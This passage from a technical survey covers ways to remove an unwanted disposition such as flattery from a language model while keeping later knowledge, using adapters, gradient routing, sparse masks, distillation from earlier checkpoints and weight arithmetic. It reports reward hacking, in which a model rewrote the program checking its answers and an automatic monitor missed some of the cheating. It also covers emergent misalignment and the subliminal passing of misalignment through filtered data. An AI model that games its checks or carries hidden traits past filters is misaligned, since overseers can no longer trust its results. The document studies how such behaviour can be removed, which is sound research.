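where A_T and A_K are the A matrices of the task and document adapters. In another, they restrict A_K to directions perpendicular to those of A_T, which makes the overlap exactly zero.

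Su and colleagues tested three Llama models, combining from one to ten document adapters. The number combined generally affected performance less than it did with ordinary document adapters, though the effect varied between datasets. They caution that the setup does not guarantee a clean separation. One reason is that a real input usually has components in both sets of directions, so both adapters respond to it. Their system also keeps the task adapter in use, whereas a reversion would remove it.

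In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained an adapter on an unwanted trait, froze it, and trained a second adapter on data that showed both the unwanted trait and a desired one. They then discarded the first adapter. Because the frozen adapter already produced the unwanted trait, training put less pressure on the second to learn it.

In one experiment, the second adapter learned from dangerous advice about extreme sports, translated into French. The desired trait was answering in French, and the unwanted one was emergent misalignment. In another, the training answers were in French but encoded with a letter-shifting cipher, and the frozen adapter supplied the cipher. After the frozen adapter was removed, the model answered in ordinary French, even though the training data contained no unencoded French, and it had not reliably learned the cipher.

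In nine experiments with five model families, this method strongly suppressed the unwanted trait but preserved less of the desired trait than two alternatives did: asking for the unwanted trait in the prompt during training, and inducing it by adding a fixed vector to the model's activations. The confidence intervals were wide. Versions with a trainable gate that could turn down the frozen adapter preserved more of the desired trait but suppressed the unwanted one less.

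In control experiments, a random frozen adapter of the same size made little difference, so the adapter's content mattered. An adapter for an unrelated trait somewhat reduced both the desired and the unwanted trait, and Riché and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to show both traits only when that adapter was present. New knowledge could become tied to a disposition adapter in the same way, even if the two are unrelated. The desired traits in these experiments were mostly ways of writing, such as speaking French or adding academic references, so the results don't show how many new facts would survive.

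In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a disposable module and a module to be kept at the same time. The unwanted behaviour was reward hacking, in which a model earns a high training score without doing the intended task. Qwen3-8B had to solve arithmetic puzzles, but it could also pass by rewriting the program that checked its answers. An automatic monitor flagged one kind of cheating and missed the others. Training on flagged attempts changed only the disposable module, while training on all other attempts changed both.

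With both modules active, the model used the flagged kind of cheating in up to 38% of its attempts. After the researchers deleted the disposable module, it cheated in 1.6%, below the starting model's 4.7%. It also solved 79.2% of the puzzles when cheating was impossible, up from 60.2%. When every attempt trained both modules, deleting one still left cheating at about 22%, because ordinary training spreads a behaviour over both.

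The method also requires some training steps in which only the module to be kept is active. Ward and colleagues found that omitting these steps made no significant difference on the arithmetic puzzles. But among six simpler tasks with a very small model, omitting them reduced performance to near zero on two and below the untrained model's level on a third. Skills learned while a module is active can evidently depend on it. The researchers add that useful skills may also end up in the disposable module, since unflagged attempts train it too.

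### Two adapters trained separately

If each adapter is trained without the other present, removing the disposition adapter gives exactly the reference model. But while both are in use, they can interfere with each other, even if each works well alone. In *HiP-LoRA* (2026), merging independently trained LoRA adapters changed scores by an average of 20.2 points. Limiting in advance how much each adapter could alter the strongest directions of the pre-trained weights reduced the average change to 5.4 points.

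Separate training also prevents one adapter from building on another. *Position* (2025) proves for a simple network that summing two adapters, each trained on a different relation, doesn't teach the model to chain the relations. For example, if one adapter stores the name of someone's mother and the other stores that woman's birthplace, the model with both adapters added still doesn't answer where that person's mother was born.

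Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *New LoRA Skills Should Read but Never Write*, allow a one-way connection between adapters. A new adapter can use the input directions of older ones but can't write to their output directions, which protects the older skills. This connection would run the wrong way for a reversion, because the older adapter would hold the disposition and the newer knowledge adapter might depend on what it read from the older one. A developer who expected to delete the disposition would want the knowledge adapter to work alone and the disposition adapter to read from it.

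### Knowledge in the base weights

A developer could instead keep the disposition in an adapter and train the base weights on new material. If the adapter stays attached and continues to train, the base may take over its job. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Action Shaping*, observed this in reinforcement learning for simulated robots. They gave a control network a second linear output layer H, scaled by a trainable number α, so that the network computed

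(W + αH)z

from its internal features z. During training, α first rose and then fell back towards zero with nothing in the training objective to push it down. Removing the second layer afterwards cost almost nothing on 20 tasks, because W had absorbed its contribution.

Moving any part of αH into W leaves the output unchanged, so the loss is flat in that direction. Chen and colleagues show that, in a simplified setting, random noise in training moves the weights along this flat direction until α reaches zero. When they froze the base, this transfer did not happen, and removing the extra layer substantially reduced performance. The base also did not absorb a nonlinear layer that it could not copy exactly, and removing that layer lowered the normalised score by 0.44 to 0.78.

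A LoRA adapter meets the condition for absorption because a change to the base weights W can reproduce the adapter's update BA exactly. If both kept training, a disposition could move into the base and remain after the adapter was deleted. Freezing the adapter prevents this. The experiments used small control networks, and adapters on a large language model may behave differently.

Training the base model with the disposition adapter detached avoids both absorption and dependence. The adapter may no longer fit the changed base when the developer reattaches it, but this affects only how well the disposition works until the developer removes the adapter.

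A mismatch is more serious for an adapter that holds knowledge. *Audit Before You Merge* (2026) found that combining adapters from public collections lowered a model's score on GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems, by 21.7 percentage points. Excluding faulty adapters reduced the loss to 9.2 points, and essentially all of that improvement came from removing one adapter trained on another version of the base. A developer could create the same mismatch by training a disposition into the base, putting later knowledge in an adapter, and then loading that adapter onto θ0.

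### How much knowledge fits in an adapter

An adapter meant to store what a model learns later needs enough capacity to hold it. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, measured capacity by training adapters to memorise sequences of 64 random tokens. Each sequence contains 704 bits of information, and the model's existing knowledge can't help predict it, so any success at prediction comes from memory.

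On a very small language model, LoRA adapters stored 2.0 to 3.4 bits per trainable parameter, compared with 3.95 for full fine-tuning. Capacity per parameter rose from 2.39 bits at rank one to 3.40 at rank 16. Adapters on the MLP layers, which process each token separately, stored about 50% more than adapters of the same size on the attention layers, which combine information across tokens. A rank-one adapter for Qwen2.5-1.5B, with 1.15 million parameters, stored about 290 kilobytes and was still improving when training stopped.

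The training method also affects what an adapter stores. At equal accuracy on an addition task, supervised training stored about three times as much information about individual examples as reinforcement learning. When the researchers planted two-digit secrets in the data, supervised training stored 92% of their content and reinforcement learning stored none, because the model rarely produced the secrets on its own and so was not rewarded for them. Deleting an adapter that holds a disposition trained by reinforcement learning may therefore remove few incidental facts.

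Facts are easier to store than random tokens, but learning them has side effects. Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter*, trained rank-one adapters on facts that Llama 3.1 8B did not know. The model learned every fact when trained on 500 and 98% of them when trained on 3,000. Its score on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common misconceptions, fell as the number of new facts grew. In almost every setup, the model also lost more existing knowledge than it gained outside the training facts. Mixing in ten known facts for every new one reduced the damage but slowed learning, and the model learned only 48% of the 3,000. Removing the disposition adapter would not repair this damage, because the knowledge adapter causes it.

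*Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (Back, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested adapters with ranks from two to 1,024 on models with eight billion parameters. Higher-rank adapters stored more information, but storage per parameter peaked at a low rank. Dividing a large fictional phone book among many small adapters worked better than using one large adapter of the same total size, provided the system always loaded the right small adapter. In a test on research papers, choosing the adapter by text similarity sometimes did worse than putting all the papers in a single adapter.

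The format of the training material also matters. Llama received a score of 3.2 from a language-model judge after training on the plain text of the papers, and 6.8 after training on a mixture of the text, summaries, rewrites, and questions with answers.

### Modules designed for deletion

Luo, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Reversible Lifelong Model Editing via Semantic Routing-Based LoRA*, give each edit its own adapter. After training, they freeze the adapter and store a key for it, which is the network's internal representation of the last token of the edited input. For each new input, the program finds the nearest key and activates its adapter if the distance is below a small threshold. Otherwise, the base model answers alone. Deleting a key undoes that edit and leaves the others in place.

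The tests used small, older models. A BERT model that sorted legal documents reached 97% accuracy on the edited material and 95% on material that should not change. The method suits individual facts better than dispositions, because a key covers only inputs very similar to the original one, while a disposition such as flattery can appear in any conversation. A model could store facts in keyed adapters and a disposition in one adapter that is always active, but a question that needs two separately stored facts would activate only one of them.

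*Separable Expert Architecture* (Schneider, Schoenegger and Bariach, 2026) describes a system in which each user has a folder of 2 to 5 megabytes that a company can delete on request. The folder contains the user's subject preferences, vectors that adjust the style of the answers, and a small personal adapter. All users share a frozen base model and four adapters for subjects such as code and security. Because training on a user's data never changes these shared weights, deleting the folder removes all of that user's influence.

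The researchers checked this by comparing answers generated without the folder with those of a model that had never been personalised. The check passed if the two differed no more than repeated random answers normally would. It passed in 82% to 89% of cases, and the researchers attribute the failures to chance variation in the generated text. For the deleted user, though, this fully restores the unpersonalised model, because the personal adapter holds both knowledge about the user and a manner of responding.

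### Sparse carriers

Lin, He and colleagues (2026), in *Crafting Reversible SFT Behaviors in Large Language Models*, confine a disposition to part of an ordinary weight change instead of putting it in an adapter. They write the model's weights as

W = W_base + M ⊙ ΔW

where ΔW is the fine-tuning change, M is a mask of zeros and ones, and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. A mask of all zeros gives exactly the base model, and a mask of all ones gives the fully fine-tuned one. The researchers look for a mask with as few ones as possible that still produces the behaviour, and call the surviving part of the change a sparse carrier.

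Each row and column of ΔW has a gate, and an entry survives only if both of its gates are open. Every gate has an adjustable score s_i and is open when the score is above zero. Training minimises

Σσ(s_i), subject to L_task ≤ ε

where σ is a smooth function that rises from 0 to 1, L_task is the error on the fine-tuning task and ε is the largest error the researchers will accept. The remaining weight changes train together with the gates, so the behaviour can move into the part that survives.

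They tried this on a fixed response, answering "I don't know" to every request, and on a Shakespearean style that a language model graded from 0 to 5:

| Model | Fixed response: mask set to zero | Response rate: full change, carrier | Style: mask set to zero | Style score: full change, carrier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 78.0% | 100%, 97.5% | 41.2% | 0.79, 0.44 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 73.4% | 100%, 99.0% | 54.5% | 1.73, 0.98 |
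| Mistral-7B | 76.7% | 100%, 100% | 50.5% | 1.75, 1.18 |
| Vicuna-7B | 38.3% | 100%, 100% | 29.9% | 0.80, 0.26 |

Compression left the fixed response almost intact. The style needed a larger part of the weight change in every model and still lost at least a third of its strength. Flattery also affects wording across many subjects, so it may resemble the style more than the fixed response. Compression reduced one side effect. Full fine-tuning on Shakespearean text lowered Mistral's score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, from 59.8% to 47.9%, while the carrier version scored 55.4%.

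Lin and colleagues did not train the models on new material before removing a carrier. A developer who did could restrict that training to weights outside the carrier, so that setting M to zero would not delete the new knowledge. But the model would still have learned it with the carrier active, so the knowledge could depend on the carrier, just as it could depend on an attached adapter.

### Choices to make before training

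All of these designs require the developer to recognise a change in disposition before or during the training that causes it. In April 2025, OpenAI did not intend to make GPT-4o more flattering and noticed the change only after release, so it would have had no reason to put flattery in a separate module. Removing an adapter also cannot undo a disposition that the base model already had, like most of the sycophancy that Yang and colleagues found in open models before preference training.

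However, the developer does not have to identify every example. Ward and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on coding tasks in which half of the examples showed cheating, and labelled only a fifth of the cheating examples. They then deleted the disposable module and tested the model on 99 new tasks. When the prompt told it to cheat, the model never did, while a model trained on the same data without routing cheated on about 80% of the tasks. Without that prompt, both models cheated on fewer than about 5% of the tasks, with no clear difference between them. Each result comes from a single training run.

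The developer also has to choose whether to leave the disposition adapter attached during later learning. If the new material is neutral, such as a chemistry textbook, detaching the adapter keeps the new knowledge independent of it. If the material shows the disposition, as a flattering chatbot's old conversations would, training without the adapter could teach the model flattery again, this time in weights the developer means to keep. Riché and colleagues' results suggest leaving the adapter attached in that case, although this somewhat impairs what the model learns. Ward and colleagues' mixed schedule, which runs some steps without the disposable module, is a possible compromise.

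The developer must also reserve enough capacity for later knowledge and keep the exact base weights each adapter was trained on. Schneider and colleagues note that personal adapters must be regenerated whenever a new base model replaces the old one, which is possible only if someone has kept the data.

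## Experiments that retrain a model toward its earlier behaviour

A developer who never put the disposition in a separate module, and whose saved weight change is out of date, can still use the old checkpoint θ0 to train the disposition away. The developer can train θ2 on θ0's outputs to restore the earlier behaviour, repeat the later training on θ0, or train θ0 on θ2's outputs to transfer what θ2 has learned since. All three methods take more compute than subtracting or averaging weights, so weight arithmetic is worth using only if its results come close to theirs.

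### The earlier version as teacher

Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, published by the AI company in October 2025, uses a model's own earlier version as the teacher. The student writes an answer, and the teacher computes how likely it would have been to write each token. Training then minimises the average over the student's answers of

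log p_student(token) − log p_teacher(token)

This average is a KL divergence between the two models' probabilities. The method is called on-policy because the student learns from its own answers, including its mistakes.

In one experiment, researchers first trained the chatbot Qwen3-8B on internal company documents. This taught it about the company but made it worse at following instructions. They then retrained the new version on general chat prompts unrelated to the documents, using the original Qwen3-8B as the teacher.

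| Stage | Questions about the documents | Instruction following (IFEval) |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 18% | 85% |
| Trained on documents only | 43% | 45% |
| Trained on 70% documents and 30% chat | 36% | 79% |
| The same, then taught by the original | 41% | 83% |

The chat data in the third row consisted of the original model's own answers. Replaying them during training prevented most of the damage, but no proportion of chat prevented all of it. With LoRA, the model learned less and still forgot. Distillation recovered four of the six lost points and also raised the document score. Thinking Machines did not report repairing the documents-only model, which had lost 40 points. The damage was a side effect of learning the documents, so the experiment had no separate change of disposition to undo.

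Fine-tuning on saved answers works less well than on-policy distillation. When the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on its own answers, it got worse at following instructions. They suggest that each batch differs slightly from the model's true probabilities, and that these errors accumulate once the model has moved away from its starting point. In on-policy distillation, the teacher stays fixed, so training keeps moving the student back toward it.

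Other developers use the same method, which Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) calls the "earlier teacher". In *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), a model had improved at knowledge, code and reasoning but lost some useful conventions. Distillation from its parent checkpoint recovered 81% of the losses on six benchmarks. The roughly 30,000 training prompts contained only mathematics and multiple-choice questions, but the model also improved again at extracting answers from a text, so the effect evidently spreads well beyond the prompts. The distillation also changed behaviour that had not needed correcting.

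That spread can erase later knowledge. θ0 gives a low probability to correct answers about events after its training, so a student that imitates θ0 on such questions unlearns those answers. *Counteraction-Aware Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation for General Capability Recovery with Domain Preservation* (2026) therefore uses two teachers, the original model for general prompts and the specialised model for prompts in its own field. *Pailitao-MMSearch* (2026) continues the specialised training while using the original model as a teacher. *Agentic-OPD* (2026) uses an older checkpoint only on problems where it does better than the student, and only on attempts that the student failed. Recovery was still incomplete, and performance on some tasks got worse.

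Neither θ0 nor θ2 is a good teacher when a user who wants praise asks about newly learned chemistry, because θ0 lacks the knowledge and θ2 gives flattering answers. The student has to learn candour on other subjects and apply it to the chemistry.

### Realignment by fine-tuning

Experiments on emergent misalignment suggest that good behaviour learned in one area carries over to others. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, fine-tuned three chatbots on harmful answers in one of twelve categories. Each category combined a subject (medicine, finance or sports) with a task (advice, tutoring, critique or summarising). They then fine-tuned each misaligned model on 4,100 good answers from a single category and tested it on 240 prompts covering 29 subjects. Misalignment fell to nearly zero for most combinations of harmful and good data,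 whichever category had caused it.

They also used the original model as a teacher for the misaligned one. On medical and financial prompts, this cut the rate of misaligned answers from 75.3% to 0.4% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 70.1% to 0.6% for Qwen3-14B. In another version, they trained the misaligned model to match the original model's probabilities for every token in the same harmful answers that had misaligned it. The rates still fell to 3.3% and 0.4%.

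Misaligned teachers, by contrast, made aligned students only partly misaligned. Askin and colleagues suggest that the models' extensive earlier safety training may explain the difference. If so, it may be easier to return a model to a heavily trained default than to restore an unusual disposition it had before.

These results provide little evidence about whether retraining preserves knowledge. The researchers scored answers for alignment and coherence, not factual accuracy. The narrow fine-tuning had taught the model to give bad advice, which the retraining also removed, and the model learned nothing else between the two. The retraining therefore returned θ1 to the behaviour of θ0, which the researchers could have recovered exactly by loading θ0.

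### Repeating the later training

If the developer has kept the later data, training θ0 on it gives the reference model, apart from random variation between runs. This takes as much computation as the later learning did, and requires the training settings and the data in its original form and order. Even then, if the data includes conversations in which the model flattered its users, training on them could bring the flattery back.

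The form of the training examples matters, so keeping a list of the facts is not enough. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught Qwen3-4B twenty invented facts one after another, then asked about the first nineteen. When training repeated each fact in two fixed formats, the model answered 1% of the questions correctly. With 24 varied examples per fact, including rewordings, questions and consequences, it answered 46% correctly.

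A further experiment varied the form of the original lesson and the form of the later ones separately. After the model was trained on ten more facts, its recall of the original fact was on average 37.6 percentage points higher if the later lessons used varied examples. The form of the original lesson made no clear difference. Corrective training is also a later lesson, so a developer who removed flattery by repeating a few stock examples of candid answers could erase more of the model's knowledge than one who used varied examples.

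The training method also mattered. Distillation from a teacher, a copy of the model with the new fact in its prompt, retained 27% to 31% when the student wrote the answers and 13% when the teacher wrote them. Both did worse than ordinary fine-tuning on varied examples, but even that lowered the model's average score on a small set of general tests from 81.0% to 62.3% after twenty facts. Repeating the same training would cause such damage again.

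A developer who is repeating the training anyway can try to prevent this. *InstructReplay* has the starting model answer a collection of general prompts before training begins, and then minimises

L_D + λL_R

where L_D is the error on the new facts and L_R is the KL divergence between the starting model's probabilities and the current model's, measured along the saved answers. Every update uses equal numbers of factual and replayed examples. Starting from θ0, this would teach the later facts while holding the model to its earlier manner, so the result could be closer to the developer's aim than the reference model itself.

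### The current model as teacher

If the later data are gone, the developer can restore θ0 and use θ2 to supply the missing knowledge. The developer prompts θ2 with questions about what it has learned, filters out flattering answers, and trains θ0 on the rest. θ0 may miss some facts, because it learns only what the questions cover.

Subliminal learning is a less obvious risk. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues told a model to love owls, had it continue sequences of numbers, and kept only the numbers from its output. A second copy of the same original model, fine-tuned on these numbers, also came to prefer owls. Misaligned models passed on their misalignment in a similar way, so removing flattery from the text might not be enough.

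Shared starting weights help to explain this. Suppose the teacher's weights are θ0 + τ and the student starts at θ0. If the network is roughly linear in its weights, one training step towards the teacher's output on any input changes the student's weights by about

Δ = η(τ·∇f)∇f

where ∇f is the gradient of the output on that input and η sets the size of the step. Then

τ·Δ = η(τ·∇f)²

which is never negative. Whatever the input, the step doesn't take the student further from the teacher's direction, and it usually brings the student closer. Cloud and colleagues proved a more general result for one small step. As *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) points out, their theorem does not guarantee that this continues over many steps.

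Here τ is τ_d + τ_k, and the developer wants to transfer only τ_k. In the two-weight model, θ2 was (2, 1), which outputs 3 on the fact (1, 1). Training θ0 on only that answer moves it to (1.5, 1.5), which is the reference model. But if θ0 is also trained on θ2's answer of 4 to the input (1, 2), the only weights that fit both answers are (2, 1). θ0 then matches θ2 on every input, including (1, 0), the input for the disposition, which was never used in this training. Training on θ2's answers to a wider range of inputs transfers more knowledge, but it can also transfer more of the disposition.

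Askin and colleagues tested a similar arrangement, using misaligned versions of Llama 3.1 8B as teachers for the original model. The teachers gave misaligned answers 83.3% of the time on average, and the original 6.7%. Fine-tuning the original on the teachers' filtered answers to ordinary prompts raised its rate to 57.6%. Using mathematics problems instead raised it to 25.6%, despite more than six times as many examples. Neutral subjects therefore reduced the transfer but did not stop it. On-policy distillation gave similar results, with rates of 67.2% for ordinary prompts and 24.5% for mathematics problems.

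Researchers disagree about how robust subliminal learning is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that it peaked at certain adapter ranks and disappeared with full fine-tuning. It also depended on the system prompt. One Qwen model named wolves in 50.4% of its answers when tested with the system prompt used in training, but in 12.9% when the system prompt was empty, compared with 8.9% before training. Askin and colleagues used LoRA, so their figures might be lower with full fine-tuning.

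However, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did get transfer with full fine-tuning, in a small model called Pythia-160M. They also tested whether the teacher and student need to share a starting point. When both came from the same Pythia model, 97% of students trained on the teacher's numbers preferred its animal more than any control student did. Among these students, the probability of naming the animal rose by a median of 35.3 percentage points. Transfer was much weaker when the teacher and student had different starting weights and a different order of pre-training data, with figures of 19% and 0.8 points. But when students learned from the teacher's token probabilities instead of its numbers, pairs from the same model had no consistent advantage.

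Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, offer a possible remedy that returns to weight arithmetic. The teacher produces several datasets on different tasks, and each one trains a separate copy of the student. The hidden trait should change every copy in much the same way, while the useful learning varies from task to task. If Δ̄ is the average weight change and S is the matrix describing how the changes vary around it, the estimated direction of the trait is

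û ∝ S⁻¹Δ̄

Multiplying by S⁻¹ shrinks the directions in which the copies differ. Using seven tasks and a Qwen2.5-7B model, the researchers recovered hidden animal preferences and suppressed them with almost no loss of task performance. The formula always produces some direction, even if there is no trait, so they recommend amplifying that direction first to see what it does. Flattery could be harder to isolate if it affects some subjects much more than others.

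### A fresh network as student

Teaching a new network also avoids the shared start. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model on equal amounts of English and Korean, then used standard unlearning methods to suppress its Korean. A randomly initialised student distilled from this model learned English but not the suppressed Korean. Fine-tuning on Korean text restored the ability much more slowly in the student than in its teacher.

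Starting from the old weights did not have this benefit. The researchers trained the original bilingual model until its outputs were almost identical to those of a teacher that had never seen Korean, but it still relearned Korean quickly. A θ2 that learns to imitate θ0 may likewise keep a disposition it no longer shows, which could make the disposition easier to bring back.

Training a new network from scratch is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried a partly random one:

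(1 − α)θ_suppressed + αβN

where N is random noise, β sets its scale and α sets how much of the old network it replaces. A larger α made the suppressed ability harder to recover but required more distillation. At its strongest setting, the method matched the robustness of a model retrained without the unwanted data, using 60% to 80% of the computation. It needed labels for only 0.01% of the pre-training data. On the larger Gemma 2 2B, the method lowered the MMLU score by 4.88%, which the researchers attribute to too little distillation.

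This is consistent with the work on subliminal learning, in which the teacher still had the trait. A developer would have to suppress the flattery in θ2 before using θ2 as a teacher. The fresh network would also lose any knowledge that θ2 did not show while teaching it. O'Neill and colleagues found that facts can leave traces in a model that no longer answers questions about them. For facts on which the model failed every question, a median of 69% of the original rise in the log-probability of the fact's statement remained. Further training of θ2 might revive such facts, but the fresh network would probably never learn them.

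### Data, compute and fidelity

| Method | Data | Compute | Main risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ0 teaches θ2 | Varied general prompts, plus some later material to protect the knowledge | An extra training run, often short | Loss of new facts; a disposition that remains hidden in the weights |
| θ0 repeats the later training | All the later data and the training settings | As much as the later training | Traces of the disposition in the data |
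| θ2 teaches θ0 | Questions covering the later knowledge | Writing the answers and training on them | Missing facts; subliminal transfer of the disposition |
| A suppressed θ2 teaches a fresh or partly random network | Text covering everything the model should keep | Up to most of the cost of training from scratch | Loss of general ability and of facts that θ2 did not show |

If clean data exist, repeating the later training is the most faithful method. Otherwise, the most practical method is to have θ0 teach θ2, because the saved checkpoint already has the behaviour and the developer need not search for it again. In a separate experiment, Thinking Machines trained a model on mathematics by reinforcement learning, then had it teach the version from before that training. The student matched the trained model in seven to ten times fewer steps than reinforcement learning had taken, with roughly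 50 to 100 times less computation.

Weight arithmetic can still compete with distillation. Wu, Zhang and Raghunathan (2026), in *Off-Policy Merging Beats On-Policy Self-Distillation for Continual Learning*, taught reasoning models new material while trying to preserve their old abilities. They fine-tuned an earlier checkpoint on the material, then scaled the resulting weight change and added it to the current model. This did better than on-policy distillation on both new and old tasks, and the model didn't have to write answers during training. However, the distillation teacher was the current model with the solution in its prompt, not an earlier checkpoint, and the aim was to add knowledge without disturbing behaviour. For a reversion, the result supports adding later learning to θ0 as a weight change, provided that change doesn't carry the unwanted dispositions with it.

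Their explanation suggests why it may not be. In a simplified model, a gate sends a share ε of each new input through the part of the network that handles an old task, and the rest through another part. Training on the new material then changes the two parts in the ratio

ε/(1 − ε)

Heavy training on the old task raises ε, so more of the new learning goes into the weights used for that task. If a strongly trained disposition has the same effect, τ_k will contain knowledge stored in the disposition's own weights, and subtracting τ_d could damage that knowledge. Fine-tuning θ0 on the later data avoids this problem.

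Models with similar scores can also have different side effects. *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026) compared ways of combining several specialised models into one. Every method changed the attention weights of Qwen3-8B by less than 0.7%, and merging changed them least on average. Yet distillation made answers 23% to 29% shorter in one set of tasks and 22% to 67% longer in another, while merging made them 3% longer in the first set and 23% longer in the second. A developer choosing between retraining and weight arithmetic should therefore compare the models' ordinary answers as well as their scores for the disposition and the later knowledge.

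## Measurements of where behaviour and knowledge sit in the network

Whether weight arithmetic can match retraining depends on how the network stores what it has learned. A developer can remove a disposition and keep later knowledge if the two use different parts of the network, but if they use the same parts, an edit strong enough to remove the disposition will also damage the knowledge.

Researchers investigate where behaviour and knowledge sit in a network by recording its internal activity and intervening in it. A language model turns each input token into a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, and each layer adds its output to those numbers. Hidden states change with the input while the weights stay the same, so a disposition can be easy to find in the hidden states but hard to find in the weights.

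### A shift that is the same for every input

Flattery can affect the answer to almost any question, whereas a fact matters only when a question concerns it. Fine-tuning for flattery might therefore push all hidden states in one direction, while learning facts changes different inputs in different ways. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, separate these two kinds of change. Let z be the input to a weight matrix, ΔW the change that a LoRA adapter makes to the matrix, and μ the average of z over many prompts. The adapter then adds

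ΔWz = ΔWμ + ΔW(z − μ)

The term ΔWμ is a constant shift, while ΔW(z − μ) depends on the input and averages to zero.

They trained adapters for 18 language models from seven families on 17 ordinary tasks, such as answering science questions, and nine behaviours. Four of the behaviours were traits: answering in French, as a pirate, as a grumpy critic or in bullet points. Three were transformations, which applied a rule the model could already follow, such as repeating the input. The other two were maps, arbitrary rules the model could learn only from the training data. One replaced the first letter of the input using a cipher, and the other assigned a word to each letter of the alphabet. The researchers then tested each adapter with only its shift and with everything except its shift.

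| What the adapter learned | Gain kept by the shift alone | Gain kept without the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tasks | 85% | 61% |
| Traits | 88% | 33% |
| Transformations | 92% | 57% |
| Maps | 74% | 26% |

The two figures in a row can add up to more than 100% because either part of the adapter can sometimes produce the behaviour without the other.

Across all nine behaviours, the shift alone kept 86% of the gain. Training only one constant vector per layer worked about as well as LoRA on the ordinary tasks (74.6% accuracy versus 74.5%). For one small model, this meant training 43,000 numbers instead of 9.2 million. In a wider test, such vectors produced the same 75 behaviours in each of 14 models. The 75 behaviours included the four traits and sycophancy, which the researchers defined as excessive flattery.

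On average, a vector trained for one task raised accuracy on that task by 12.4 percentage points and lowered accuracy on the other 16 tasks by 0.4 points, the same drop that a random vector of equal length caused. If fine-tuning makes a model flatter its users through a shift like this, a developer could remove much of the flattery by subtracting one vector per layer.

The maps result complicates this hopeful reading. The maps are the closest thing in the experiment to later knowledge, because the model could not have learned the answers in its earlier training. Without the shift, they kept 26% of their gain, less than the traits did, and the word table kept only 19%. The maps would have survived if the shift held only a manner of answering and the input-dependent part held the facts. Deleting the shift of a fine-tuning that taught both a disposition and new facts could therefore remove the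 facts at least as thoroughly as the disposition.

Another experiment by Gröger and colleagues suggests why. They trained 24 sets of vectors on different word tables and averaged them. The average kept what the tables had in common, the operation of looking something up. They then trained another set of vectors, on top of the average, to hold the entries of one table. The model needed both the average and the entries to answer correctly. With only the average, it invented an entry in 98% of its answers, and with only the entries, it wrote ordinary text, as if it had never seen the table. A network can therefore still contain a fact after losing the means of using it.

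A constant vector per layer could hold only about 200 table entries. When an adapter learned 100 entries, its shift alone kept 76% of the gain, but when it learned 500, the shift kept only 14%. A year of learning involves far more than 500 facts, so most of that knowledge must depend on the part of the adapter's effect that varies with the input, though it may also need the shift.

In these tests, the researchers removed a shift that came from the same adapter that had learned the table. In any one matrix, the disposition's shift is τ_dμ and the shift from later learning is τ_kμ, so a developer with all three checkpoints could subtract only τ_dμ and leave everything that τ_k adds at that matrix. Without θ1, the developer can calculate only the sum (τ_d + τ_k)μ, and removing it could make the new facts unusable. Even with θ1, removing the disposition's shift could disturb the new facts, because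 the later layers learned them while receiving that shift.

Removing only part of a shift may not achieve much. When the researchers shrank the trained vectors to 80% of their length, the vectors kept at least 90% of their effect, and they kept about half of it at 61%. Similar thresholds make some behaviours survive the averaging of checkpoints. The result also depends on how the shift is removed. On the ordinary tasks, two other methods left 84% and 75% of the gain instead of 61%.

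Full fine-tuning, like LoRA, moved the hidden states of different inputs in almost the same direction, so the shift is not just a product of LoRA's low rank. But when the researchers trained the same matrices without the low-rank limit, the shift alone kept 69% of the gain on traits, compared with 87% for LoRA. A disposition from full fine-tuning may therefore be somewhat harder to reduce to one vector per layer.

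### How new facts hide old ones

A common shift can also make a model appear to have lost knowledge it still has, which researchers call spurious forgetting. In *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) studied this by training a small transformer on biographies of two groups of invented people, A and B. For each kind of fact, such as a home town, they split the possible answers in half and gave one half to each group. They then fine-tuned the model on new people whose answers all came from group B's half.

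The model's recall of group A collapsed before it learned the new facts. As training continued, recall partly recovered and then slowly declined. The model never saw group A again during fine-tuning, so the facts that returned must have survived the collapse. When the new people's answers came from both halves, recall declined slowly from the start, with no collapse or recovery.

Palit and colleagues reproduced this pattern in a much simpler network that links questions to answers. The network represents each question i by a vector

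k_i = √ρ·u + √(1 − ρ)·e_i

where u is a direction common to all questions, e_i is specific to one question, and ρ sets the size of the common part. The first layer multiplies k_i by its weights to give a hidden state h_i. The specific parts of different questions are almost perpendicular, so the overlap between any two questions is about ρ. As in the two-weight model, training on one input then changes the network's response to others that overlap with it. The hidden state of an old fact moves at a rate of about

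−ρδ̄

where δ̄ is the average gradient of the error with respect to the hidden states of the new facts.

If all the new answers lie in group B's half, these gradients point the same way, and every hidden state moves towards that half. Group B's answers then score higher than group A's, although the differences that distinguish group A's facts from one another have barely changed. If the new answers come from both halves, the gradients largely cancel.

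The recovery depends on normalisation, a step in every transformer that rescales hidden states to a standard size. Without it, group A never recovered. Because the size is fixed, a large common shift shrinks the part that identifies each fact. This helps at first, when the specific parts for the new people still point to wrong answers. Once the network has learned the right answers, the shift interferes, so training reduces it and group A's facts become accessible again. Small changes to individual facts keep accumulating, causing the slow, lasting decline.

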